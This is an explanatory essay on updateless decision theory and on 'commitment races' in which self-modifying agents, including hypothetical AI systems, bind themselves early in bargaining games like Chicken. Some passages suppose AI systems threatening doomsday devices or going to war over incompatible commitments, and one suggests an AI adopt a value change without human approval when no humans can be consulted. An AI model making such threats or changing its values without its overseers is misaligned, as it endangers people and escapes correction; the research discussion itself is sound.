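In a simple compromise, the agent updates on the results of its calculations but not on its observations. It begins with a prior over possible worlds and revises all its estimates whenever it calculates something. When it observes something, it keeps its prior and asks which response would have been best across all the worlds it considered possible.

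Such an agent pays when Omega uses a coin but refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated to be even. A commenter who defended this rule in a discussion with Soto accepted that loss because counterlogical muggings are probably rare. In return, the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking and never has to act on mathematics it knows to be wrong. The rule therefore resolves Wyeth's objection about early mathematical errors, but not Demski's example of the repeated coin toss.

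Soto's first objection was that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. He appealed to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. For example, an agent that reads the digit off a calculator learns a mathematical fact through its senses.

The commenter replied that one can define observations as whatever comes through the agent's senses and computations as whatever it works out internally. This distinction is precise, but it has odd results, because an agent would pay if it read the digit off a calculator but refuse if it worked out the same digit in its head.

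Soto also objected that some agents may exploit those that follow the rule. If everyone agreed not to take advantage of what others calculate, he would be happy to do the same, but he doubts that all advanced agents will settle on this. The rule already fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent that accepts what it calculates about the closed box takes both boxes and misses the $1 million. In a conflict, an opponent could likewise adopt a threatening policy and let the agent learn of it by calculation.

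The commenter suggested that the agent could protect itself with a commitment device, for example by building another agent to act for it. But it would have to use the device before doing the calculation that causes the trouble. Soto pointed out that the agent would then be choosing a commitment before it had thought much, which the rule was meant to avoid.

### Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

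An agent can also be wrong because it never thought of something. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that its prior left out. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with had it known of the possibility, then follows the best policy still available under that prior.

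Suppose the agent thinks of a new kind of opponent because of something it has just seen. It asks how likely that opponent should have seemed before the observation, whereas an agent that updated in the ordinary way would ask how likely the opponent is given the observation.

Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice faces a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in its own interest, while a "crazy" one dares (drives straight on) whatever she does. Alice will dare if the predictor swerves, so the only open question is how she responds if it dares. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

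| If the predictor dares, Alice will | Result with a normal predictor | Result with a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, since it foresees this and swerves | −10, since they crash | −10p |
| Swerve | −1, since it foresees this and dares | −1 | −1 |

Alice doesn't know at first that crazy predictors exist, so she plans to dare. When the predictor dares, she realises it may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and crashes. If she is open-minded, she swerves when p, the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor, is above 1/10. If she thinks p should have been 50%, the expected value is −5 for daring and −1 for swerving, so she swerves. If she thinks it should have been 5%, the values are −0.5 and −1, so she dares, although an updateful agent in her place would swerve to avoid the crash.

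A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. It can foresee that daring will make her aware of crazy predictors and that she will then swerve, so it dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a version of the rule that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. This version protects Alice from the normal predictor but makes her crash into the crazy one. They show that no rule can always avoid exploitation and always follow the best policy under the revised prior, and they prefer to follow the best policy.

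In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, the person who first described commitment races argued that the problem returns. Agents can influence one another's priors by acting in ways that nobody expected. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent with a strategy it had never considered, and the agent would give in once it revised its prior. Knowing this, others would hurry to commit to strange strategies.

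The reply was that an agent aware of such opponents from the start would also have wanted to swerve, so the revision makes it no worse off than a fully aware agent. The critic asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats may also have wanted to do so all along. Both points seem right. Open-mindedness fills a gap in the agent's prior, but it doesn't protect the agent from opponents who benefit from the change. Their benefit depends on the revised prior, since Alice gives in only if she thinks she should have put the probability of a crazy predictor above 10%.

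The rule also needs a method for assigning priors to new possibilities, and Macé and colleagues don't give one. A popular proposal in philosophy is to keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities the agent already knew about. If Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow before she had heard of sleet, she should still think so afterwards. Critics reply that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues also leave logical uncertainty for later work, so their rule doesn't yet cover the case where an agent becomes aware of a theorem and its proof at the same time.

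An open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, in which case it isn't reflectively stable. For example, others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, so the agent could influence them more effectively by committing to one.

### Demski's defence of open-mindedness

Demski argues that an agent should also revise its prior when it learns more about which prior it ought to have. Suppose humans know exactly what they value and want to build a UDT agent to pursue it. They have narrowed the choice of prior to two candidates but can't tell which represents their own beliefs, though the agent will be able to find out. If giving the wrong candidate any significant weight would lead to disaster by the standards of the right one, the humans would want the agent to find out which is right and then discard the other. Demski thinks the same reasoning applies to us, because we are still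 working out which prior we endorse.

The commenter cousin_it replied that ordinary UDT can already do this. A policy can include "do the long calculation, then act on the answer", and a UDT agent will choose that policy if it is the best one. Demski answered with an example about learning values. An agent assigns a probability of one half each to rainbows and puppies being what it should value, and it will find out which before it acts. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. In what Demski calls the "nosy neighbour" case, rainbows count just as much in the world where puppies matter, and vice versa.

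| Policy | Ordinary case | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the ordinary case, the UDT agent learns what to value, as cousin_it expected. With nosy neighbours, it makes rainbows even after finding out that only puppies matter, because rainbows made in the puppy world still count under the rainbow hypothesis. Cousin_it doubted that such values make sense. Demski replied that a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense, and that an agent may need to learn in order to rule it out.

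Soto objected that nothing makes this kind of update safe. Other agents could punish an agent for updating on which beliefs it endorses, just as Omega punishes it for updating on a coin. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly when that assumption failed. He also hoped that an agent facing a repeated mugging could get some of the benefits of each approach by paying only some of the time.

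One of his sketches treats the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent starts with $50 and Omega will ask up to five times about the same toss. If the agent pays k times, it ends with 50 − 10k dollars on the losing side and 50 + 100k on the winning side. Under a standard bargaining rule, it chooses the k that maximizes the product of these amounts.

| Payments | Losing side | Winning side | Product |
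|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | $40 | $150 | 6,000 |
| 2 | $30 | $250 | 7,500 |
| 3 | $20 | $350 | 7,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $550 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an agent that maximises expected value would pay all five times. (Demski used payments ten times larger and a prize a hundred times larger, with the same result.) Soto replied that this spreads the losses around without removing them, because the agent still has to pay or refuse each time. Demski didn't disagree, and the sketch doesn't explain why the losing side would accept a bargain in which it gives up money and receives nothing in return.

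### UDT 1.01: using the beliefs of the latest self that could still commit

Diffractor's UDT 1.01 changes which past self the agent defers to. Diffractor distinguishes observations that a policy can plan for from those it can't. The agent can decide in advance how to respond to a coin toss. But to choose among policies, it must estimate what each would lead to, and those estimates are new information. If it tries to plan for the estimates too, choosing a policy takes more calculations, whose results it hasn't planned for either.

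UDT 1.01 takes the agent's situation and current estimates and returns a single action. For each action, the agent calculates how much its overall expected utility would change if it took that action slightly more often in situations like this one. It then takes the action with the largest gain. Different parts of that gain depend on different beliefs.

| Effects of the action | Beliefs the agent uses |
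|---|---|
| On what happens next | Its present beliefs |
| On earlier events, for example through a prediction | Those of the past self that expected the effect |
| On branches that did not happen | Those of the latest self that did not yet know which branch would happen |

A further term covers cases where a past self thought that an early commitment had advantages its later self would overlook.

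Suppose that at breakfast the agent believes Omega's coin is fair. At noon an unexpected calculation shows that the coin has only a 5% chance of landing on the winning side. Omega tosses it at one o'clock, and it loses. At breakfast the agent valued paying at $45. Just before one o'clock it valued paying at 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −$4.50. UDT 1.01 uses the later estimate, so the agent refuses to pay. If the noon calculation had confirmed that the coin was fair, the agent would have paid.

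Diffractor explains why only the latest self that could still commit is suitable. That self knew more than any other self that cared about both branches. After the toss, the agent's selves know the result and no longer care about the other branch. Much earlier selves would rather wait for more information before committing. The agent can't consult its future selves, and it may be unable to work out what a self in another branch would believe, especially if that branch has different mathematics.

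The agent can also break a commitment when the stakes are much higher than it expected. With a fair coin and a reliable Omega, paying is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 through its effect on the winning branch. If the agent learns that it must pay $1,000 instead of $10, the direct loss counts for 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so it refuses.

To make the calculation manageable, Diffractor assumes that effects are roughly additive. In an additive environment, changing the agent's behaviour at one decision point shifts the probability of a later observation by the same amount whatever it does elsewhere. The agent no longer needs a separate description of the world for each policy. It needs only a baseline and the effect of each decision point on each other one. In a world with two actions and two observations per step, this takes the following quantities of numbers:

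| Steps | Any environment | Additive environment | Effects on expected utility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 896 | 56 | about 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 × 2^1023 | 1,047,552 | about 1,000 |

The quantity grows double-exponentially for arbitrary environments and exponentially for additive ones. The last column shows a further reduction, achieved by having the agent estimate how each future decision affects its present expected utility without working out how the effect arises. For example, it may learn from experience that keeping secrets tends to help without knowing exactly when or why. The numbers still grow exponentially, and Diffractor found no principled way to reduce them further by grouping similar situations.

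Additivity also limits how much the agent must shape its later decisions around their influence on early events. If an environment that rewards only one exact policy dominates the agent's prior, a UDT 1.1 agent will follow that policy forever. But in an additive environment, a hundred decisions can't each raise the probability of the same early event by 3 percentage points, because the total would be 300 points. Most decisions must therefore have little influence on that event.

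Diffractor uses this to make Wyeth's worry precise, comparing the probability of a situation with how much a decision there would influence the agent's first moments. If the influence becomes negligible relative to the probability as time passes, the agent will outgrow its early mistakes. This may not happen in histories that the agent considered very unlikely, where it may keep deferring to its early self.

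Diffractor shows that, under certain assumptions, shifting slightly towards UDT 1.01 is at least as good as shifting slightly towards any other algorithm, but calls those assumptions concerningly strong. One of them fails if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but isn't smart enough to predict what the agent will do later. Diffractor also couldn't simply plug a logical inductor into the rule to supply the agent's beliefs.

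Even when probabilities are additive, expected utility may not be. In Diffractor's example, an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals the chance p that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/4, at 0.5625. Whether the agent should fight slightly more often depends on how often it already fights. A rule based on small changes can find this optimum, but it may get stuck in other problems. In the two-button problem, an agent that usually presses red on both turns gains nothing by pressing green slightly more often, so it may never find the better policy of pressing green twice.

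### Kosoy's dynamically consistent update

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory allows an agent to update without ever disagreeing with its past self. The agent keeps a set of candidate environments, rather than assigning a probability to each one, and judges a policy by how well it does in the worst of them. Such an agent could come to regret its plans if it updated in the obvious way, by keeping only what each environment implies about the future.

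Suppose a light will turn red or green. If it turns red, the agent chooses between a risky option and a safe one. If it turns green, the agent simply receives a payment. There are two candidate environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of red | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Payment if green | 0 | 20 |
| Risky option after red | 10 | 0 |
| Safe option after red | 4 | 4 |

Before the light changes, planning to take the risky option is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in Environment 1 and 0.75 × 20 = 15 in Environment 2, so its worst case is 5. The safe plan is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 in Environment 1 and 0.25 × 4 + 15 = 16 in Environment 2, so its worst case is 2. The agent therefore plans to take the risky option. But if it sees red and considers only what happens from then on, the risky option has a worst case of 0 and the safe one has a worst case of 4, so it abandons its plan and takes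 the safe option.

Kosoy's update keeps two extra numbers for each environment. One is the probability λ of reaching the present situation. The other, b, is the expected utility that comes from the cases where the agent doesn't reach it:

**Value of an act after updating:** the smallest value, over all candidate environments, of λ × (value of the act from here on) + b

After seeing red, the agent has λ = 0.5 and b = 0 for Environment 1, and λ = 0.25 and b = 15 for Environment 2. It again values the risky option at 5 and the safe one at 2, so it keeps to its plan.

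The same method can handle counterfactual mugging if each environment contains a different prediction by Omega. The agent must also exclude environments where Omega is wrong, for example by treating a wrong prediction as so good that it never counts as the worst case. If the agent considers paying after a losing toss, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5 × 100 = 50, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 50 = $45. If it considers refusing, b is zero because Omega would have predicted the refusal, and refusing is worth $0. The agent therefore pays, even though it has updated on the toss.

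To calculate b, the agent has to know what it would have done in situations that didn't arise, and roughly how well that would have gone. It doesn't need to know what it will do from here on. This gave Diffractor the idea that an estimate of b is enough, without a full account of the agent's policy in every other branch.

The updated agent always agrees with its past self, so updating can't correct a past self that was wrong about which environments were possible. If every candidate environment contains the same error, the agent will keep that error after every update. And if one candidate is an absurdly bad world that the agent's choices could improve slightly, that world may still determine the worst case after the agent has seen that it is somewhere else. For such a world, λ may be zero, but b can still depend on what the agent does in its actual world, as in the mugging.

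## Commitment races between agents that can bind themselves

An agent that fixes its policy early may be stuck with poor beliefs, so it has reason to think longer first. But if it may meet other agents that can also bind themselves, it also has reason to hurry, because the others may give way to whoever commits first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this pressure can lead agents to commit before they have thought enough, sometimes with disastrous results for all of them.

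### Binding oneself in Chicken

The agents most at risk choose actions purely by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and describes them as both bullies and cowards. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many more threats.

Chicken, the game of two drivers heading towards each other, shows what happens when two such agents meet. In this version, Alice's payoff comes first:

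| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice dares | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice can throw away her steering wheel, which binds her to dare, but she doesn't know whether Bob has done the same. If she waits, she expects Bob to bind himself first, in which case she will yield and get 1. If she binds herself now, she gets 3 if Bob yields and 0 if he has bound himself too. If he yields with probability p, binding herself is worth 3p on average, which is better than waiting when p is above one third. If Alice and Bob each think the other will yield with probability one half, each expects 1.5 from binding and 1 from waiting, so both bind themselves and get 0.

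The result depends on what Alice expects to happen if she waits. If both drivers would yield after both waited, waiting would be worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p, and binding would be better only when p is above one half. An agent is therefore most tempted to bind itself when it expects its rival to commit if it doesn't.

Commitments can also clash when no agent means to bully another. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a scenario in which two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

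Both standards seem reasonable, but they can give very different splits. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, they get nothing if they fail to agree, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain, so Alice gets $66.67 and Bob gets $33.33. If Alice has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

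### Thinking less in order to commit first

Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. Suppose Bob lives on a distant planet and will never send Alice a message, but she has a copy of his source code. If she works out that he will dare whatever she does, she is in the same position as a driver who has watched him throw away his steering wheel. If she had stopped thinking sooner, she could have bound herself to dare, and Bob might then have worked that out and yielded.

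Reasoning about a rival can therefore do the same harm as observing it. Bluffing doesn't help, since a rival that can follow an agent's reasoning will see the bluff. Kokotajlo thinks this gives agents a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as they can, because becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. An agent that rewrites itself the way Garrabrant describes would be making all these commitments.

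Dai concluded that if several AI builders use a design like UDT2, each has an incentive to give its AI less time than would otherwise be best to think before choosing its program. The AI can then commit before it works out what the other AIs have committed to, and they may work out its commitment and adapt to it.

Suppose two builders start with equal planning budgets, and their AIs will play Chicken. If the budgets stay equal, both AIs yield and get 2. If one AI plans for less time than the other, it commits first and gets 3, while the other gets 1. Halving a budget also costs an AI 0.5 through worse decisions elsewhere. The table gives the first builder's result:

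| | Rival keeps its budget | Rival halves its budget |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the budget | 2 | 1 |
| Halve the budget | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Halving the budget is better in both columns, but if both builders do so, each gets 1.5 instead of 2. They then face the same choice again with smaller budgets. The cuts stop only when another one would lose a builder more than the 1 point it gains.

Dai later pointed to a possible way out from discussions in 2009. If two builders reason alike, one that cuts its budget should expect the other to cut too, so its choice is between 1.5 and 2. But Dai was uncomfortable with relying on such arguments to decide how long an AI should think.

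One commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. If Alice wears a blindfold, Bob gains nothing by throwing away his wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because it binds Alice to act on her prior whatever Bob does. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each dares half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their games and average 1.5 each.

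### Bargaining with commitments in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, when Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle between parties to convince each other that they can't retreat. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this formally. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much of a pie to demand. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

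In Crawford's model, rational bargainers who know how likely each cost of backing down is may still fail to agree and end up with nothing. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reports that equilibria without disagreement typically exist when a high cost is likely. When a high cost is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

A simplified version of the model in Dutta's paper shows why. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie. Suppose the high cost has a probability of 20% for each side, independently, and both sides plan to demand half. If one of them demands 60% instead, it can expect the following:

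| Who can't back down | Probability | Share for the side demanding 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 55% |
| Only the side demanding 60% | 16% | 60% |
| Only the other side | 16% | 50% |
| Both | 4% | 0% |

(When both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.) The average is 52.8%, so an agent gains by asking for more. In one equilibrium, both sides demand 60%. They lose the whole pie 4% of the time and average 48% each, although they could have had 50% for certain.

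Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model, each attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability q. If q is 1, three outcomes survive when the bargainers repeatedly rule out strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative. One side takes everything in two of these outcomes, and the third carries a high probability of conflict. If q is below 1, the only surviving outcome is that both sides attempt to commit and end in conflict with probability q², which is 81% when q is 90%.

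Dutta objects that the commitment devices in this model sometimes force a bargainer to back down whatever the other side does. In Dutta's own model, each side chooses whether to back down. If the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both sides observe it with a slight error, a larger demand makes it harder for the opponent to back down, so each side has a reason to ask for less. When both sides face the same cost, this incentive removes disagreement. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), lets the parties bargain over many rounds and makes the cost of backing down rise with the amount conceded. Parties that would renegotiate any wasteful delay then agree immediately.

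The more optimistic results depend on bargainers who can still back down by accepting a penalty. An AI that can rewrite its own code might make backing down impossible, however much it demands. On the other hand, all these bargainers know how much there is to divide and what the others prefer, and none of them can simulate the others. The models therefore show that commitment can lead rational agents into conflict, but they don't establish how often this would happen with AI systems.

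The number of parties who must agree also matters. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, there is always an inefficient equilibrium when everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, probably because the majority can leave out anyone who has committed to an excessive demand. Agents that can each do serious damage on their own are closer to the case where everyone must agree.

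People who can commit behave better than these theories predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A selfish responder who could commit in advance should have insisted on 10 euros, but most responders committed to roughly half. When both sides could commit at the same time, both stayed close to an equal split. In the later rounds, pairs who could commit wasted almost no money, while pairs who could not still lost a significant amount.

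Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. The participants also had an obvious fair split to aim for. Alice and Bob don't have one when they divide their $100, and agents with very different values may not have one either.

### Whether updateless agents would race

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival's commitment. Suppose a rival offers to share $10 with him but demands $6, and he thinks $5 is fair. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would earn the rival a little less than $5 on average. If the demand were $9, he would accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time. A rival that knows this gains nothing from an excessive demand, however early it commits.

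The same approach works in Chicken. If Alice yields to a daring rival just under two thirds of the time, the rival averages slightly less than 3 × 2/3 = 2 points, and 2 is what it would get if both yielded. But against a rival that would dare regardless, Alice averages just under two thirds of a point, when she could have had 1 by always yielding.

A commenter in a discussion with Martín Soto concluded that updatelessness is the general solution to commitment races. An updateless agent can learn that its rival has committed without being forced to yield. It can also consider that it may be a simulation in the rival's mind. If so, refusing to yield could persuade the rival not to commit.

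Soto answered that this depends on the agent's prior. With probability r, the rival works out Alice's policy and chooses its best response. Otherwise, the rival always dares.

| Alice's policy | Rival responds to her policy | Rival always dares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yield to a rival that yields, but resist a daring one | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 + 4r/3 |
| Always dare | 3 | 0 | 3r |

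Here "resist" means yielding just under two thirds of the time. An updateless Alice should always yield if r is below 1/4, resist if r is between 1/4 and 2/5, and always dare if r is above 2/5. Two updateless agents that each put r at 1/2 will both dare and get 0. Neither will change its policy when it learns what the other has done.

Yudkowsky would reject the 3 in the bottom row, because he doesn't expect a sufficiently intelligent rival to give in so easily. If responsive rivals also resist, always daring averages only 2r, which is worse than resisting for any value of r. So each agent gains by racing if it expects the others to submit, but not if it expects them to resist.

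Soto sees no reason why all superintelligent agents should start with the expectation that removes the race. An agent that begins by believing that most others simulate it and adapt to it will want to be stubborn. Another might punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, to make them adopt it. Yudkowsky's policy limits but doesn't prevent the damage when agents disagree about fairness. Under it, if Alice demands $66.67 of the $100 and Bob thinks she should get $50, he will refuse slightly more than a quarter of the time.

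Resisting threats can also end badly when the other side makes a mistake. In 1984, Derek Parfit described two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the master, who can see this, stops making them. Then the master forgets and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it here. Schwarz draws the same distinction in his objection to functional decision theory.

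Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that a solution exists even in theory, and didn't know how to turn his answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

### Delays and conditional commitments

One proposal would make every commitment tentative for a fixed period. Suppose the period is one minute and Alice registers a commitment to dare. A second later, before seeing hers, Bob also registers a commitment to dare. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw. Only the party that registered second may make its decision depend on the other's, so Bob can submit "withdraw if Alice confirms". If Alice confirms, she gets 3 and Bob gets 1, whereas without the delay both would have got 0.

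The parties can also use the delay to find a better deal. In one example with different payoffs, Alice would gain 10 by daring and Bob would lose 20 by swerving into a hedge. Bob realises that they could both stop. If he publicly declares Alice the braver driver and pays her 1, she gets 11 and he loses only 1. A further rule lets her make her withdrawal conditional on his promise.

For this to work, the agents must already have agreed on a registry that records when each commitment was made, and on a way to discourage commitments made elsewhere. The author considers this the hardest part. Bob could also confirm anyway, hoping that Alice will back down. The agents still race to register first, and a registry cannot date a commitment that a distant agent discovers only by reasoning.

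Agents might do without a registry if each made its commitment conditional, for example "I will dare unless I find that you have already committed to dare." A commenter suggested that such exceptions would protect an agent from committing in ignorance. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to decide which exceptions to include. While deciding, it may realise that a certain kind of rival will threaten it regardless, and give in by adding an exception for that rival.

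DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But this would encourage the other to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment. If both commitments contain this exception, the systems also need to have agreed which of them gives way.

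Another suggestion is that agents commit early to settle on a shared view of the facts when they meet, and then apply some bargaining solution to it. That way, the commitment wouldn't rely on their early beliefs about the world. However, they would need to agree in advance on which solutions are acceptable and how to reach a shared view, and the example of Alice and Bob's $100 shows how much the choice of solution can matter.

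### Rewarding fair counterparts

The commenter who defended updatelessness in the discussion with Soto also suggested that agents treat the choice of decision procedure as a strategic move. If Alice's procedure makes her yield to any agent that always dares, her rival does best by becoming such an agent and making this obvious to her. She should instead choose a procedure under which rivals do best by cooperating on fair terms.

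In this scheme, Alice's and Bob's programs first look for a joint plan that both rank as best overall. In Chicken, this might be for both to yield, or to toss a coin to decide who dares. If they can't agree, Alice's program falls back on a policy that gives Bob slightly less than he would have received under the plan Alice considers fair, and Bob's program does the same to Alice. Each then has a reason to move towards the other's standard of fairness, and neither gains by avoiding information.

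The programs need compatible standards of fairness from the start. In the $100 example, Alice's program holds Bob to less than $33.33, and Bob's program holds Alice to less than $50. Alice and Bob therefore get less than $83.33 between them and lose the rest. This is better than a war, but each side may still hope that the other will change its standard. The programs must also read each other well enough to recognise a shared plan.

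### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make their conflicts less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and DiGiovanni's agenda outlines further work planned at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

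In one version, the agents keep their original demands but agree on a less harmful outcome if negotiation fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both adopt a renegotiation program, they still make the same demands, but when these clash, they compete for control without using such a device. Agents could also simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

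An agent can instead give its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. For example, the successor might strongly want to prevent the deletion of a meaningless file. Someone who would have threatened to destroy a factory now does slightly better by threatening the file. The successor is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, only the file is lost.

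DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who submit programs that can read each other's code. They prove that, under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Under similar conditions, each can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where neither player can do better without hurting the other. The players don't need to agree on a particular improvement beforehand. In our version of Chicken, the efficient outcomes are that both yield or that exactly one does, so this minimum is 1. Two agents that had both committed to dare would get at least 1 each instead of 0.

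Such a safety net can also make daring more attractive. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob yields. Without a safety net, binding herself to dare is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so she prefers to wait and get 1. If a clash gives her 1 instead of 0, binding herself is worth 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, so she dares. Bob may refuse to take part if he expects this.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure Bob. The weaker condition is that Alice demands the same amount as she would if Bob had not taken part. The stronger is that she demands the same amount as she would if she had known in advance that he would not take part. Suppose Alice demands 60% of a pie whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had she known that he wouldn't. She meets the weaker condition but not the stronger. Researchers disagree about whether the stronger condition is necessary.

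Safe Pareto improvements don't require agents to share a standard of fairness, which is a considerable advantage over the other remedies. But the 2025 result assumes that the players commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that each player expects opponents who decline to renegotiate not to bargain harder against those who are willing to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, show that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard for some of the kinds of commitment they examine.

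Timing may also be an obstacle, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An earlier commitment could accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal, even one that would make later conflicts less destructive. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans.

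### Committing before looking at the other side

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that superintelligent agents don't need to rush. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates its rival, because the rival's commitments can't influence it until it runs that simulation. The post also proposed a graded punishment to limit the damage when two commitments overlap.

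Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie and leaving 49%. When they discover the overlap, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment widens the other agent's shortfall and so leads to more punishment, but both shares settle at 47%, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47.

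The second punishment is meant to deter greedy guesses. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in case its rival had asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if the guess was wrong. But the punishment also leaves both agents with much less when their demands overlap more. If both demand 60% and leave 40%, each gets 20%. The scheme therefore requires agents to have similar ideas of a fair split and a shared way to measure it. They must also be able to decide what to demand without modeling each other too accurately.

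Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to a rival that bound itself unconditionally, provided the rival did so without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless to the agent, because it rewards only rivals that it couldn't have influenced. But if agents add such exceptions, rivals benefit from making unconditional demands without knowing about them, and the race may return. The author still thought graded punishment might keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

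A commenter defended the original conclusion on different grounds. If an agent makes itself as immovable as a rock, refusing its demand punishes its earlier decision to become one. If many agents tried this, others would start to suspect every rock they met. The author thought this might better explain why races end fairly, but wasn't certain that they do. The argument works only if the refusal can somehow influence the earlier decision, even when a much simpler mind made that decision.

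### Whether to leave the problem to future AI

Kokotajlo originally argued that even an advanced AI could still make such mistakes, because an agent in a race has to commit before it becomes intelligent enough to avoid them. An AI would also find commitments easier to make than people do, because it could alter its own code.

Kokotajlo later became more optimistic but still treated the problem as one of his top priorities. He doubted that real agents would start out as pure consequentialists unless someone built them that way. Agents that have evolved or learned among others usually acquire some defences against exploitation, and bullying becomes less rewarding as more agents have them. An AI could also study how human societies have handled oaths, threats and fairness, and it could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain.

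He accepted that there might be no simple decision theory that does as well in these situations as a wise person, but he expected societies of AI systems to coordinate better than humans do. He compared the remaining risk to kidnapping. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

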